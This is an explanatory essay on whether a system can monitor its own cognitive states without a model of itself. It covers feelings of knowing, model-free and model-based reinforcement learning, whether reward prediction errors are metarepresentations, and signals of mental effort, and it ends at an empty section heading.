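# Model-free and model-based self-monitoring: can a system track its own states without a model of itself?

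## What is the difference between a self-signal and a self-model?

Metacognition is the monitoring or control of a cognitive process, such as remembering or deciding, using information about that process. Examples include a student who stops revising a chapter because it now feels familiar and a quiz contestant who presses the buzzer before the answer has come to mind. In 2022, the philosopher Peter Carruthers and the psychologist David Williams argued that metacognition can take two very different forms. In the form they called model-based, a thinker represents its own states using at least a simplified model of its own mind, while in the model-free form it represents some state or process in itself without one.

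Carruthers had opened the subject a year earlier by asking a narrower question, whether a creature could explicitly represent its own mental processes without concepts of the mental or anything like a theory of mind. Humans use a theory of mind to explain themselves and one another. It consists of concepts such as belief and memory, and assumptions about how beliefs and memories produce behaviour. According to Carruthers and Williams, hardly anyone had looked for a creature that could represent its own mental processes without such a theory. Research on human metacognitive judgements and most attempts to find metacognition in animals dealt with the model-based form.

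Here, a self-signal is a single internal quantity or state that carries information about the system's own processing, such as a feeling of effort. A self-model is a structured representation of that processing, with parts that the system can update and combine to predict new cases. A self-model need not be a theory of mind. For example, a table of which study methods work for which kinds of material has parts and yields predictions, but it contains no concept of belief. The table would pass Carruthers's 2021 test, which excludes only a theory of mind and its concepts. It would still be a model, though, so a signal that depended on it would not be model-free.

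### The monitored process and the process that monitors it

The standard framework comes from memory research. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) divided cognition into an object-level, where learning and remembering happen, and a meta-level above it. In monitoring, information flows from the object-level to the meta-level, and in control it flows the other way. They compared monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Control can start, continue or stop an action, but it yields no information about the object-level, so a system that controls its own remembering also needs monitoring.

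Nelson and Narens also held that the meta-level contains a dynamic model of the object-level, such as a mental simulation of it. They took the need for a model from a 1970 demonstration by Conant and Ashby about the control of dynamic processes. Read strictly, this principle rules out model-free metacognition by definition. O'Neill (2025) describes a similar, emerging view on which metacognition evaluates the plausibility of certain propositions about a self-model. The philosopher Joëlle Proust (2019) argues instead that thinkers can pursue informational goals, and monitor their progress reliably, without representing their mental states as mental states. She calls this procedural metacognition. Because a definition cannot settle this disagreement about what monitoring requires, the definition at the start of this section mentions only information about the process and leaves open whether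 that information is in a model.

The prefix "meta" is ambiguous in a second way. In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers distinguishes processes that direct and regulate other processes from processes that represent them. Carruthers calls the regulating processes executive, and they include directing attention and holding something in working memory. The representing processes involve metarepresentations, which are representations of other representations or of mental processes. A first-order representation, by contrast, is about the world or the task. Someone searching memory can start with a first-order question, such as "What was on the screen?", and act on whatever comes back. Asked later, the person will report "I was trying to remember", which is a metarepresentation, but the search itself may not have involved one. In support, Carruthers cites people with autism, who often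 have severe difficulty with metarepresentation and still retrieve and use memories successfully. This evidence is indirect, because people who have difficulty with metarepresentation may still be capable of it, but it supports the claim that a process can be regulated without being represented.

Model-free metacognition is therefore a rather narrow category. It requires more than executive control, because something must represent the system's own state, but that representation can't depend on a model of the system.

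### One memory search, monitored in two ways

Suppose a person tries to recall the capital of Finland and nothing comes to mind. In the simplest design, a clock stops the search after ten seconds. This is control without monitoring, because the clock runs the same way regardless of how the search is going.

Suppose the search produces one number, f, which starts near 0 and rises towards 1 as attempts at retrieval fail. A rule stops the search when f passes 0.8. The number is a candidate self-signal because it varies with how the search is going and the system acts on it. The arrangement has no other parts. The value 0.8 is the same whether the person never learned the answer, learned it but used a bad cue, or keeps retrieving a similar name that gets in the way.

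Human memory appears to contain something of this sort. A feeling of knowing is the sense that one knows an answer one can't currently recall. In Nelson and Narens's account, a fast preliminary feeling of knowing determines whether a search begins, and people can report this feeling sooner than they can produce the answer. If a pass through memory finds nothing, the search continues as long as the feeling stays above a threshold and the person is willing to keep trying. In their data, when people ended a search with no answer, those with a stronger feeling of knowing had taken longer to give up. When people gave a wrong answer instead, the strength of the feeling was unrelated to how long they had taken. This pattern would be expected if the feeling governs giving up in particular, although a correlation cannot show that it does.

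A system with a self-model would have f, but it would also represent reasons why searches fail and something that helps in each case. If the cue was bad, it could run through the alphabet or recall the last time the name came up. If another name got in the way, as when people asked for the capital of Australia retrieve Sydney, it could set that name aside and start again. If it had never learned the answer, it could consult an atlas. Nelson and Narens describe this type of structure for learning, which they call a metacognitive library. The library holds an estimate of how fast each available strategy will work for each kind of item. A learner can use it to form an expectation about a strategy before trying it on an item, which a single running number does not allow.

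The self-model is worth having only when failures have different causes. If every failed search in a person's life came from never having learned the answer, f and a stopping rule would work as well as the library and use far fewer resources.

### Cached values and maps

Carruthers and Williams's labels are familiar from reinforcement learning, the theory of how a system learns from reward which actions to take, but the contrast behind them is older. In the first half of the twentieth century, the psychologist Edward Tolman argued against the dominant view that learning only strengthens connections between stimulus and response. Dolan and Dayan (2013) recount in *Goals and Habits in the Brain* that rats that had wandered through a maze with no reward in it later learned the way to a reward faster than rats new to the maze. Tolman concluded that the rats with earlier experience had formed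 a map of the maze.

In 2005, Daw, Niv and Dayan gave the contrast a computational form in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*. For each action in each situation, a model-free learner caches one number that summarizes the reward the action will eventually bring. A model-based learner stores what leads to what, and works out an action's worth when needed by following each branch of possible consequences to its end. Dolan and Dayan point out that "model" here means a mental model. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) explains that the other strategy is called model-free because it has no representation of the causal structure of the environment.

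An experiment with rats can distinguish the two. Experimenters train hungry rats to press a lever and then enter a food magazine to get a pellet. Away from the lever, they make the pellets less desirable, either by feeding the rats their fill or by pairing the pellets with illness. Then they return the rats to the lever but deliver no pellets, so the rats cannot learn anything new about the outcome during the test. A rat that uses a map should press less straight away, because its map links the lever to a pellet it no longer wants, while a rat that uses a cached value should keep pressing.

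The arithmetic of caching shows why. Write Q for the cached value of an action, r for the reward that follows at once, and Q′ for the cached value of the next action. After each step the learner makes the correction

Q ← Q + α(r + Q′ − Q)

where α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the speed of learning. The bracket is the reward prediction error, the gap between what the learner got and what it expected, with Q′ standing in for rewards still to come. (Shea (2012), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, holds that such errors already concern the learner's own representations.)

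Suppose that pressing the lever and entering the magazine each have a value of 1 for a rat, and that α is one half. The pellet then becomes worthless, but this time the pellets keep coming. On the first trial, the value of pressing stays at 1 because the value of the next action, entering, is still 1. The rat then tastes the pellet, and the value of entering falls to 0.5. The value of pressing falls to 0.75 on the second trial and 0.5 on the third. The loss of value spreads backwards one action at a time. A learner with a map instead changes the pellet's value from 1 to 0 at the end of the branch, so pressing is worth nothing before the rat presses again.

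Rats show both patterns. Daw and colleagues report that moderately trained rats press less after devaluation, whereas extensively trained rats press as before. If the task offers two actions for two different foods, even extensively trained rats remain sensitive to the change. Damage to one set of brain structures removes this sensitivity, while damage to another preserves it, which is the best evidence that there are two controllers rather than one that gradually becomes less flexible. Daw and colleagues propose that the brain follows whichever controller's estimate is more certain at the time. Caching needs a lot of experience but little computation at the moment of choice. Following branches uses experience efficiently but takes more time and memory, and errors accumulate with each step.

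*Goals and Habits in the Brain* also describes methods that fall between the two, of which the successor representation is the best known. For each situation s, it stores a number M(s, s′) for how often the learner can expect to visit every other situation s′, with later visits counting for less. If R(s′) is the reward in s′, the value of s is the sum over all s′ of M(s, s′) × R(s′). If a reward changes, the learner can compute the new value at once. If s no longer leads where it did, the stored M is wrong and the learner has to relearn it. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* (2021) notes that people show this same weakness in experiments. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) shows how model-based computation might be built on a core of model-free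 learning.

### What carries over to self-monitoring

The contrast between one number and a structure also applies here, and so does the test for it. We can find out which of them a system has by changing the circumstances and seeing whether it adjusts before it has had new experience. Suppose that in the memory search, the questions change from capitals to the names of old schoolmates, which tend to come back only after a minute or so, and the system is told this beforehand. A system with a self-model can change the part that represents how quickly such names come back, and search for longer from the first question on. A system with only f and a stopping rule still gives up at 0.8, and it misses names it would have found by searching longer, until enough misses have shifted the threshold. There should be in-between cases too. A system might keep a separate threshold for each kind of question,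 which is more than a single signal but much less than an account of why searches fail.

But the same example also shows a limit of the analogy. A cached value goes out of date because it summarises past reward, whereas the number f measures the current search and drops as soon as the search picks up. The threshold, which sets the system's response to f, is slow to change. A model-free self-signal can therefore be up to date while the system's response to it is outdated, so an experiment that finds slow adjustment has not yet shown whether the signal or the response was outdated.

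The subject matter also differs, because in reinforcement learning the model is a model of the environment. A rat planning a route through a maze uses a rich model, but that model need not include anything about the rat's own processing. An animal can also have model-free habits without monitoring itself. In reinforcement learning, "model-free" describes how a system arrives at a value, and one can check this by reading the algorithm. In Carruthers and Williams's sense, the term applies only to a state that represents something in the system. Whether a given state does so is much harder to establish, and reading the algorithm does not settle it.

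### Two senses of "explicit"

Carruthers asked about explicit self-representation, but "explicit" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In the first sense, a representation is explicit if a distinct internal state carries it and other processes can use that state. The number f is explicit in this sense if the stopping rule can use it, along with whatever raises effort or prompts the person to ask a friend. A search that gradually stops has no explicit representation of failure if none of its internal states represents failure. In the second sense, "explicit" means conscious, or available for report in words.

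A state can be explicit, meaning usable, without anyone being conscious of it. For example, a logic program could set a flag whenever two statements in its own store contradict each other, and draw no conclusions from either statement while the flag is set. The flag is a distinct state that the program uses, and we can say this without assuming that the program is aware of anything.

Fleming, Dolan and Frith (2012), in *Metacognition*, treat three matters as separate dimensions: whether a representation is about the world or about another representation, whether a piece of behaviour depends on another piece of behaviour (as a confidence rating depends on an earlier choice), and whether the state is accessible to consciousness. They add that how independent these dimensions are is an open empirical question. People sometimes adjust their behaviour after an error without reporting that they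 made one, so behaviour can depend on one's own earlier behaviour without a report. Fleming and colleagues' notion of conscious access includes both availability to other processes and the capacity to report, which need to be separated here. Carruthers's question makes most sense if "explicit" means usable by other processes, since he and Williams went on to look for cases in animals, which cannot report anything. Below, "explicit" has that meaning unless the text notes that a source means consciousness.

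### Production, content and use

Whether a self-signal can exist "on its own" is at least three questions. Does producing the signal require a network of other representations? Does the signal need such a network to be about the system rather than something else? Does using the signal require one?

The machinery that produces f does not have to represent the system's own processing, since a counter of failed retrievals would be enough. It is less clear what produces human feelings of knowing. In experiments that began in 1976, Nelson and Narens showed people pairs of numbers and words once each and asked which of the words they would later recognise. People gave highly consistent answers when asked again, but the answers had almost no predictive value. In 1979 they compared three groups of 27 or 28 people. In the group that saw each pair once and took the test immediately, 63 per cent showed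 a positive relation between their judgements and what they later recognised, which could have been chance. The other two groups had studied each pair until they recalled it correctly once. The figure was 71 per cent for those tested after a week, a marginal result, and 86 per cent for those tested after three weeks, which was well beyond chance. Nelson and Narens concluded that people can monitor an item only once it is well registered in long-term memory. The groups differed in delay as well as in learning, so the experiment does not isolate the cause. Still, it suggests that a feeling of knowing becomes informative because of the condition of the memory, whatever the person believes about memory in general. It leaves open whether people also use such beliefs to form the judgement.

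The dispute over content is harder, because the same value can be interpreted in several ways. When f stands at 0.8, it might represent that this search is failing, that the question is difficult, or that an answer is unlikely to be rewarded. The last two are not about the system. Fleming and colleagues raise the same difficulty for confidence. A person who rates a choice as probably right may be using information about the choice, or only the information about the stimulus that led to it. Carruthers makes a similar argument about people and animals that decline a difficult test. He argues that they imagine responding, the response seems unlikely to succeed, and they have a bad feeling about it. On his account, the feeling is about the action, and nothing in the episode represents their own uncertainty. One possible reply is that a signal is about the system only if it is linked to other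 representations of the system, in which case no signal could be about the system on its own. Another is that the signal's function is enough to make it about the system.

A system needs very little to follow a rule that stops the search when f reaches 0.8. People's searches are more complicated, because the reward on offer affects how long they continue. To weigh f against a reward, a system must represent the reward, so the signal has to connect with other representations. These form a network, but they represent the world and what the system wants from it, so they are not a self-model. By contrast, choosing a better cue because f is high requires some representation of what tends to go wrong with searches.

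A signal may well be isolated in one of these respects and not in another. Suppose a person notices mounting frustration over a forgotten name, puts it down to tiredness and goes to bed. A simple counter might have produced the feeling, but the person used a fairly rich self-model to respond to it. Conversely, a brain might compute f by comparing the present search with a detailed record of how earlier searches went, then pass the result to a rule that can only stop the search.

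## Can a lone signal be about the system that produces it?

The memory search did not settle whether its number f was about the system or the question being asked. Reward prediction errors are a better test of what gives a signal its content. Their arithmetic is simple, and neuroscientists have found a signal in the brain that fits it fairly well. Shea argues that these errors are metarepresentations. If he is right, a single quantity can be about the system that produces it, even in a creature with no concept of a mind.

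### What the error carries and what it leaves out

The learning rule from the rat example left out one detail, which is that learners usually count later rewards for less. With a discount γ between 0 and 1 to allow for this, the error δ is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is again the reward, and V(s) and V(s′) are the estimated values of the current state and the next one. The correction works as before, at a speed set by α:

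V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Suppose no further state follows, so the middle term drops out. A learner that expected 0.6 and receives 1.0 has an error of 0.4, as does one that expected 0.1 and receives 0.5. If α is one half, the estimate of 0.6 rises to 0.8 and the estimate of 0.1 rises to 0.3. The same error can arise without any reward. If a state worth 0.5 leads to a state worth 1.0, and γ is 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

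The error therefore gives only the size and direction of the miss, not which estimate missed or why. An error of 0.4 could come from a lucky draw, a lasting improvement in the world, or an estimate that was poor from the start.

The evidence that brains compute such a number comes largely from recordings of dopamine neurons. Shea draws on 1997 work by Schultz, Dayan and Montague, in which monkeys had learned that a cue, such as a light or a sound, came about a second before a squirt of juice. The neurons fired more at the cue and did not respond to the juice. When juice came without the cue, they fired more just after the juice. When no juice followed the cue, they fired less at the moment it was due. Neurons that only registered reward would have responded to the expected juice and ignored the cue. The neuroscientists Starkweather and Uchida describe the match between this activity and the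 error in the learning algorithm as exceptional.

Dopamine activity does not perfectly match the formula for reward prediction error. Gershman (2017), in *Dopamine, Inference, and Uncertainty*, notes several deviations and explains them by supposing that beliefs about how cues relate to outcomes modulate the errors. Gardner, Schoenbaum and Gershman add that dopamine also seems to signal errors in sensory predictions unrelated to reward. The brain's signal may therefore be more complex than the formula, and producing it may take a fairly rich model of the environment, though that would still not be a model of the learner.

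### From correlation and use to content

Shea's argument depends on a strict test for metarepresentation. A price tag, for example, represents what an object costs. Remarking that the price is higher than last week is a metarepresentation because it concerns what the tag represents, whereas remarking that the tag came out of a dot-matrix printer concerns only its physical form. For Shea, a state counts as a metarepresentation if its correctness condition (what has to be the case for the state to be accurate) concerns the content of another representation. For an instruction, the equivalent is a satisfaction condition, which is what has to happen for the instruction to be followed.

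This test does not require concepts. A state can have a correctness condition even if the system could never think "my estimate was too low". Philosophers call such content nonconceptual. Carruthers and Williams (2019) also allow nonconceptual monitoring to count as metacognition, provided that the system represents the process in some way and does not merely control it.

The argument starts from the estimate V(s), which is itself a representation. Its content is how much reward an action brings on average, and it can be wrong. The prediction error varies with the difference between that content and the feedback. It depends on both, since a reward of 1.0 gives an error of 0.4 if the estimate was 0.6 and −0.4 if it was 1.4.

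The case also depends on how the error is used. The process that receives it revises the estimate in proportion to the error, and over many trials this brings the estimate closer to the actual rewards. Shea concludes that the error has two contents. Its indicative content is that the learner's estimate differs from the current feedback by a certain amount. Its imperative content is to revise the estimate up or down accordingly. Both contents concern what another representation represents, so the error passes the test.

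The formula does not specify which estimate the error concerns, but the price tag example suggests how Shea's account can handle this. A tag that reads "£5" gives the price of the object it hangs on without naming that object. Likewise, the error concerns whichever estimate the learner has just used, because the learning process applies the error to that estimate. Timing and wiring identify the estimate, as a name or description would in a sentence. The signal does need at least one other representation, the estimate, but that estimate is about the world, and nothing in the arrangement amounts to a self-model.

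### Could the signal simply be about the world?

One can accept all of the arithmetic and still deny the conclusion. On this deflationary reading, the error's content is only that the world turned out better or worse than expected. Someone relieved that a heating bill is lower than they feared is thinking about the bill. Their expectation helped cause the relief, but the relief need not be about the expectation.

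The phrase "than expected" already refers to a state of the learner, so a reading that is wholly about the world has to replace it. The obvious replacement is the average, so that the signal means the reward was larger than this action usually brings. In a stable environment, an experienced learner's estimate will be close to the average, and the two readings coincide. They differ when the estimate is wrong. Suppose an action pays 0.5 on average, the learner's estimate is 0.9, and the learner receives 0.5. The reward equals the average, so a correct signal about the world would be 0. The actual error is −0.4, which lowers the estimate to 0.7 if α is one half. The deflationary reading therefore counts the signal as inaccurate just when it helps the learner most, whereas Shea's reading counts it as accurate and explains the learner's improvement by that accuracy.

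On a subtler reading, the signal's content may be that the reward exceeded 0.6 by 0.4, where 0.6 is just an amount of reward and not an estimated amount. Similarly, a cook can check the level of milk against a line on the jug without thinking of the line as anyone's estimate. The arithmetic does not rule out this reading, since r − V(s) subtracts one amount from another whatever the amounts represent.

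Shea considers and rejects deflationary strategies, and the imperative content he assigns to the error is the better answer to this one. By the time the error arrives, the reward has passed, so only the estimate is left to revise. A critic could respond that the instruction is only about the physical store, as in "strengthen this connection", which would group it with the dot-matrix printer. But every computation in the brain has a physical description of that kind, including those that nearly everyone takes to be about food or levers. If the physical description removed the error's content, it would remove the estimate's content too. Shea's case is therefore stronger for the imperative content than for the indicative content, where the cook's jug remains a fair comparison.

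A critic might also try to do without the signal altogether. When no further state follows, the update rule can take another form:

V + α(r − V) = (1 − α)V + αr

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the old estimate and the new reward. With an estimate of 0.6, a reward of 1.0 and α at one half, it gives 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, just as before. A learner built this way behaves identically but never computes the difference, so it has no state that could be about its own estimate. Behaviour alone cannot show which kind of learner an animal is, but the dopamine recordings suggest that brains do compute the difference and carry it in a distinct signal. That would make the error explicit by the standard in Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2021).

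Carruthers's 2021 paper criticises Shea's suggestions and argues that the most plausible cases of explicit metarepresentation without a theory of mind are appraisals of the value of mental effort. A prediction error would have been a natural candidate, since no one supposes that computing it requires a theory of mind or anything like a concept of the mental. Carruthers holds that when animals decline difficult tests, their bad feeling is about an action and not about their own uncertainty, which resembles the deflationary reading of prediction errors.

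Another reason to look beyond prediction errors is that, in the formula, the error is used only to correct the estimate that produced it. Even if the error is about that estimate, the learner cannot use it to decide whether to think longer or ask for help unless another process receives it. A signal of effort is more promising because a system could weigh it against the expected gain from continuing.

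### Evaluations instead of representations

The philosopher Carrie Figdor, in *Shannon + Friston = Content*, rejects Shea's conclusion on different grounds. She agrees that prediction errors have content, and that this content bears on how well the system's states fit its circumstances, but she denies that the errors represent anything. In her view, they are evaluations, a separate kind of contentful state.

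Figdor's argument begins with a puzzle about how a difference can be about anything. On the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account, a signal's content is how it changes the probabilities of states of the world. If fire and rain were equally likely beforehand, smoke might move fire to 0.9 and rain to 0.1, and the content of the smoke signal is that pair of changes. Peter Godfrey-Smith objected that an animal needs to know how probable things are now, and gains nothing from also knowing how far the probabilities have moved. Figdor answers that this depends on what the receiver already has. A receiver that already has an expectation needs only the correction, and sending it the full probabilities again would waste energy. In the smoke example, a receiver that already puts the probability of fire at 0.5 needs only the correction of 0.4, which would be useless to a receiver with no estimate.

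Figdor glosses the content of a prediction error as "Discrepancy of this size in this direction". A prediction error can itself be wrong, but she thinks it goes wrong differently from a belief. If the true discrepancy is 0.4, a signal that encodes 0.2 understates it, and she calls this misevaluation optimistic. A signal that encodes 0.6 overstates it and is pessimistic. A misevaluation therefore has a direction and a degree, whereas a belief is ordinarily just true or false. She also argues that a belief ought to match the world, while a prediction error encodes a failure to match. She warns that saying it matches a discrepancy would add a strange new kind of object to the things that minds can be about.

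Discrepancies do not seem especially strange, since the difference between two quantities is no more mysterious than the quantities themselves. Direction and degree are not unique to evaluations either, since a speedometer can also read too high or too low, by a little or a lot. Figdor allows that a signal can encode the actual difference, and calls this a "Goldilocks" signal. That looks very much like meeting a correctness condition, which is all Shea needs. If Figdor's distinction does hold, a prediction error could bear on the system's own states without representing them. It would then fall outside Carruthers and Williams's definition of model-free metacognition, which requires representation.

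### Prediction errors throughout the brain

Such signals may also occur outside reward learning. According to predictive processing, a theory of how the whole brain works, layers of models constantly predict their input. Each layer sends predictions to the layer below, receives errors in return, adjusts itself to account for them, and passes any remainder upwards. Pain and Mann (2024) argue in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* that Shea's conclusion extends to these errors.

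Pain and Mann's argument uses teleosemantics, a family of theories on which content depends on function. In the version they take from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, a signal passes between a sender and a receiver that selection or learning has shaped to cooperate. The receiver must produce some effect, and its success depends on a condition it cannot detect directly. If acting on the signal makes the receiver more successful, the explanation of that success must include a relation between the signal and the condition. This relation gives the signal its descriptive content, and the effect gives it its directive content. In the case of prediction error, the lower layer sends the signal and the layer above receives it. Pain and Mann take the descriptive content to be the size of the difference between the prediction and the input, and the directive content to be to revise the model or to act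 to change the input. Since the descriptive content concerns the content of a prediction, the error is a metarepresentation.

The reward learner in Shea's argument is model-free, so its error concerns a single stored estimate. A predictive hierarchy, by contrast, contains many models, and Pain and Mann hold that the error concerns the prediction, not the model that produced it. A false model can produce a true prediction, so a small error does not show that the model is sound. These models, like a rat's map of a maze, are about the world, so a system could rely entirely on models to perceive and still monitor its own predictions without a model of itself.

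Another objection is that the account is circular. Error signals keep the models accurate, but they are supposed to be about predictions that the models produce, so it is unclear which has content first. Pain and Mann reply that a representation can get its content in one way and stay accurate in another. A model has content because its structure resembles the causal structure of the world. The resemblance may be only rough at birth, and error signals then improve it. This reply seems right, and it also applies to the simple learner, whose estimate of 0.6 represents an amount of reward before any error has corrected it.

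Pain and Mann's main example helps their case less. A person wakes at night, sees a sinister figure in the corner, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. Pain and Mann assign both the predictions and the prediction errors the content that there is a sinister figure. That content is about the bedroom, which fits poorly with the claim that an error is about the inaccuracy of a prediction. Perhaps one signal can have both contents, but then the appeal to function has not ruled out the deflationary reading, which needs only the content about the bedroom.

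The extension also makes metarepresentation very common. Shea notes that people often regard it as a particularly sophisticated achievement. But if Pain and Mann are right, and if the brain contains such hierarchies (a question they leave open), early stages of vision produce metarepresentations all the time. Some will conclude that metarepresentation requires little, and others that the test for it is too easy to pass.

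### Which theories of content permit a lone self-signal

Theories that define content purely by statistics too readily allow a signal to be about the system that produces it. Sebastián and Artiga's *Information and Metacognition* examines Marius Usher's proposal that a state R represents S if S makes R more likely than anything else does, and R makes S more likely than any other representation does. Suppose a person watches a red object move. One visual pathway represents the motion, another represents the colour, and a later state combines them. Because moving objects produce the combined state by way of the motion representation, the combined state correlates at least as well with that representation as with the object. The theory then gives no reason to say that the combined state represents the object and not the motion representation. Sebastián and Artiga conclude that such theories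 cannot distinguish a metarepresentation from a representation of the world that is caused by another representation. For the same reason, such theories would not settle the dispute over prediction errors whenever the learner's estimates are close to the true averages.

A lone signal has its best chance of being about the system that produces it under theories that add function to correlation. In the general theory Shea published in 2018, content depends on task functions. Egan reports that Shea defines a task function as an output that a system produces robustly, and that either serves a designer's purpose or persists because it has helped the system through evolution, learning or survival. An internal state represents something if its correlation with that thing explains how the system performs the task. A single state can meet this condition, and it can be about the system if the correlation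 is with one of the system's own representations.

The neuroscientist John Krakauer thinks that such a theory counts too many systems as having representations. He holds that representation requires at least a model that can run independently of current input. A model-free learner would then have no representations, and its prediction error would not be about anything. Shea replies that Krakauer has confused how we find out that a system has representations with what makes it the case that it has them. We need general relativity to explain Mercury's orbit but not a cannonball's path, yet it applies to both. The analogy shows that simple systems could have representations even where we can explain their behaviour without mentioning them, but concluding that they do requires accepting Shea's account of content. Shea also sets aside beliefs, desires and conscious states, so his theory does not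 settle what a conscious feeling of difficulty is about.

Unlike functional content, content that comes from structure cannot belong to a lone state. On a map, the distance between two marks represents the distance between two places, but a single mark represents no distance. In discussing how cells in a rat's hippocampus might represent space, Shea accepts the philosopher Elisabeth Camp's view that structure comes in degrees. A rat might store a list of pairs of neighbouring places, activate chains of cells whose order and timing correspond to a route, or use the whole pattern as a map. Only the last has the holism of an ordinary map. A self-model would have structural content, because relations among its parts would represent relations among the system's own processes. The same system can have both kinds of content. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, argues for pluralism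 about what fixes content, and Pain and Mann assign structural content to models and functional content to the signals between them.

The most demanding theories tie a state's content to its role in inference, as Sellars and Evans did for concepts. On such a view, a prediction error cannot be the thought that one's estimate was too low, since a system that has only the error has no general idea of an estimate or of being wrong. Shea can accept this, because his claim is only about nonconceptual content. That content is limited because the signal does not combine with anything else. A learner with an error of 0.4 can use it to correct the estimate it has just used, but not to represent that its estimates tend to be too low after a long rest, or that another animal has made the same mistake.

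## Which signals are the best candidates for self-monitoring without a model?

Carruthers and Williams defend two signals that, unlike a prediction error, a creature could weigh when deciding what to do next. One is a signal of mental effort, which represents how much of its limited executive resources the creature is using. The other is a representation with the content "unknown", which they find in curiosity, interest and failed memory searches. They attribute both signals to animals as well as people.

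They reject two other claims about model-free metacognition in animals. In his own papers, Carruthers has argued against two familiar candidates, prediction errors and the uncertainty of animals that decline a hard test.

### Putting a price on mental effort

Multiplying 17 by 24 in one's head takes more mental effort than typing the numbers into a calculator. According to Carruthers and Williams, a signal in the brain grows stronger as a task engages more executive resources. They describe it as an analog magnitude, which represents one quantity by another, as the height of mercury in a thermometer represents temperature. The creature usually appraises this signal as unpleasant, which counts against continuing the task.

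In 2013, the neuroscientists Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen proposed a theory of how such a price enters a decision. It concerns cognitive control, the processes that keep thought and behaviour on task when habit would take them elsewhere. As *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* explains, the theory treats control as a choice about reward, and aims to explain whether people apply control, where they apply it and how much. In its basic form, the expected value of applying control c in situation s is

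EVC(c, s) = Σ P(o | c, s) × V(o) − C(c)

where o is a possible outcome, P(o | c, s) is its probability given that control, V(o) is its value, and C(c) is the cost of the control. The sum covers all the possible outcomes.

Suppose a person will earn a prize of 10 for finding the one error in a contract, and can either check it line by line or skim it. Checking finds the error with probability 0.8 and takes effort worth 3. Skimming finds it with probability 0.5 and takes effort worth 0.5.

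Checking: 0.8 × 10 − 3 = 5

Skimming: 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 = 4.5

The person should check. If the effort of checking rises to 4, perhaps because they are tired, checking is worth only 4 and they should skim. The contract and the prize are the same as before, so the decision changed only because of the effort, which is a fact about the person.

The other terms matter just as much. If checking had only a 0.7 probability of finding the error, it would again be worth 4. If the prize fell to 5, checking would be worth 1 and skimming 2. People seem to respond to these terms. Frömer, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation*, found that participants exerted more control when the reward was larger and when control did more to secure it.

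### Does the forecast need a self-model?

The figure of 0.8 is a forecast of what the person's own concentration will achieve. Whether the formula therefore requires a self-model depends on what the creature stores.

A very simple creature might cache one net value for each strategy, 5 for checking and 4.5 for skimming. If the cost of checking rose to 4, it would keep checking until experience had lowered the cached value. A better design caches the payoffs before costs, 8 and 5, and subtracts the current costs. This creature switches to skimming as soon as the cost of checking reaches 4, because 8 − 4 is less than 5 − 0.5. But if the prize falls to 5 instead, it wrongly keeps checking, because it still calculates 5 for checking and 4.5 for skimming when the true values are 1 and 2. Only a creature that stores the probabilities separately from the prize can adjust to both changes immediately.

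Storing the probabilities separately is a step towards a self-model because they describe how well a mental strategy works, but it may be a small step. Someone can know that pulling harder will open a stiff jar without understanding muscles, and an animal could likewise learn that attending in a certain way leads to food. A full self-model would also predict how well checking would work in new cases, such as late at night or in a foreign language. The formula takes the probabilities as given. A creature can therefore make some use of a cost signal with only cached payoffs, but using it as flexibly as the formula allows probably takes at least part of a self-model.

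The engagement signal exists only while the creature is working, so it is well suited to deciding whether to continue. To choose between two tasks in advance, the creature needs to remember or predict the effort each requires.

Part of the forecast is not about the person. Frömer and colleagues point out that factors beyond a person's control partly determine some rewards, which limits what effort can achieve. For example, an employee who discovers that bonuses depend on seniority has learned about the firm but not about their own ability to concentrate.

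A signal of effort alone also can't determine what kind of control to apply. *Understanding cingulotomy's therapeutic effect in OCD through computer models* describes a control signal as having both an identity, which corresponds to a choice of task, and an intensity. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment* describes a finding that people tend to respond quickly when good performance earns a reward, and slowly and accurately when poor performance brings a penalty. A rising sense of effort could lead someone to ease off, but it would not show whether they should have been quicker or more careful.

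### What effort represents

Accounts differ on how the brain produces a signal of effort. Kurzban and colleagues suggested in 2013 that effort arises from comparing the current task with the available alternatives. Effort would then represent opportunity cost, the value of what one gives up by carrying on. Shepherd notes in *Conscious cognitive effort in cognitive control* that this seems to require a model-based computation. Carruthers and Williams object that this computation would often be too demanding. They propose that executive engagement instead evolved to carry a default cost, which roughly summarises what one usually gives up during it. Such a signal could take very little computation to produce. *Computational Models of Anterior Cingulate Cortex* describes a simple model by Botvinick in which a signal of conflict between competing responses may drive creatures to avoid effort.

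The two accounts differ about what the signal represents, and the difference matters when a person has nothing better to do. A passenger stuck in an empty waiting room with a difficult crossword gives up almost nothing by attempting it. A strong sense of effort over the crossword would be a mistake if effort represents opportunity cost, but accurate if it represents engagement. A default cost would produce the sense of effort even then, which fits the engagement account better.

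Shepherd lists other accounts of what effort represents. Kool and Botvinick treat it as the cost of labour compared with leisure, which is higher for someone who is already working hard. Lukitsch proposes that a sense of effort signals uncertain progress and prompts the person to apply more control. Shepherd thinks the literature has not settled what effort represents, or whether its representations are model-free.

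Even so, effort is a better candidate than the number f in the memory search, which might have represented only the question's difficulty. When a student gives up on a hard problem, the effort stops but the problem stays just as hard, so the signal follows what the student is doing and not just the task. A critic could borrow Carruthers's treatment of declined tests and say that effort is about an action, but the action here is mental, so a signal of how much it demands is about the student's own processing.

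People can also tell effort apart from related feelings. Shepherd describes a 2015 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which participants pressed one key for a common letter and another for a rare one. After each block of 70 trials, they rated their anxiety, frustration, hopelessness, boredom and effort. They made fewer errors in blocks when they reported more effort, and more errors in blocks when they reported more hopelessness. However, participants who had noticed few errors might have inferred that they had tried hard, so the result does not show that they based their ratings on a signal of effort.

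### A patient who adapted without feeling effort

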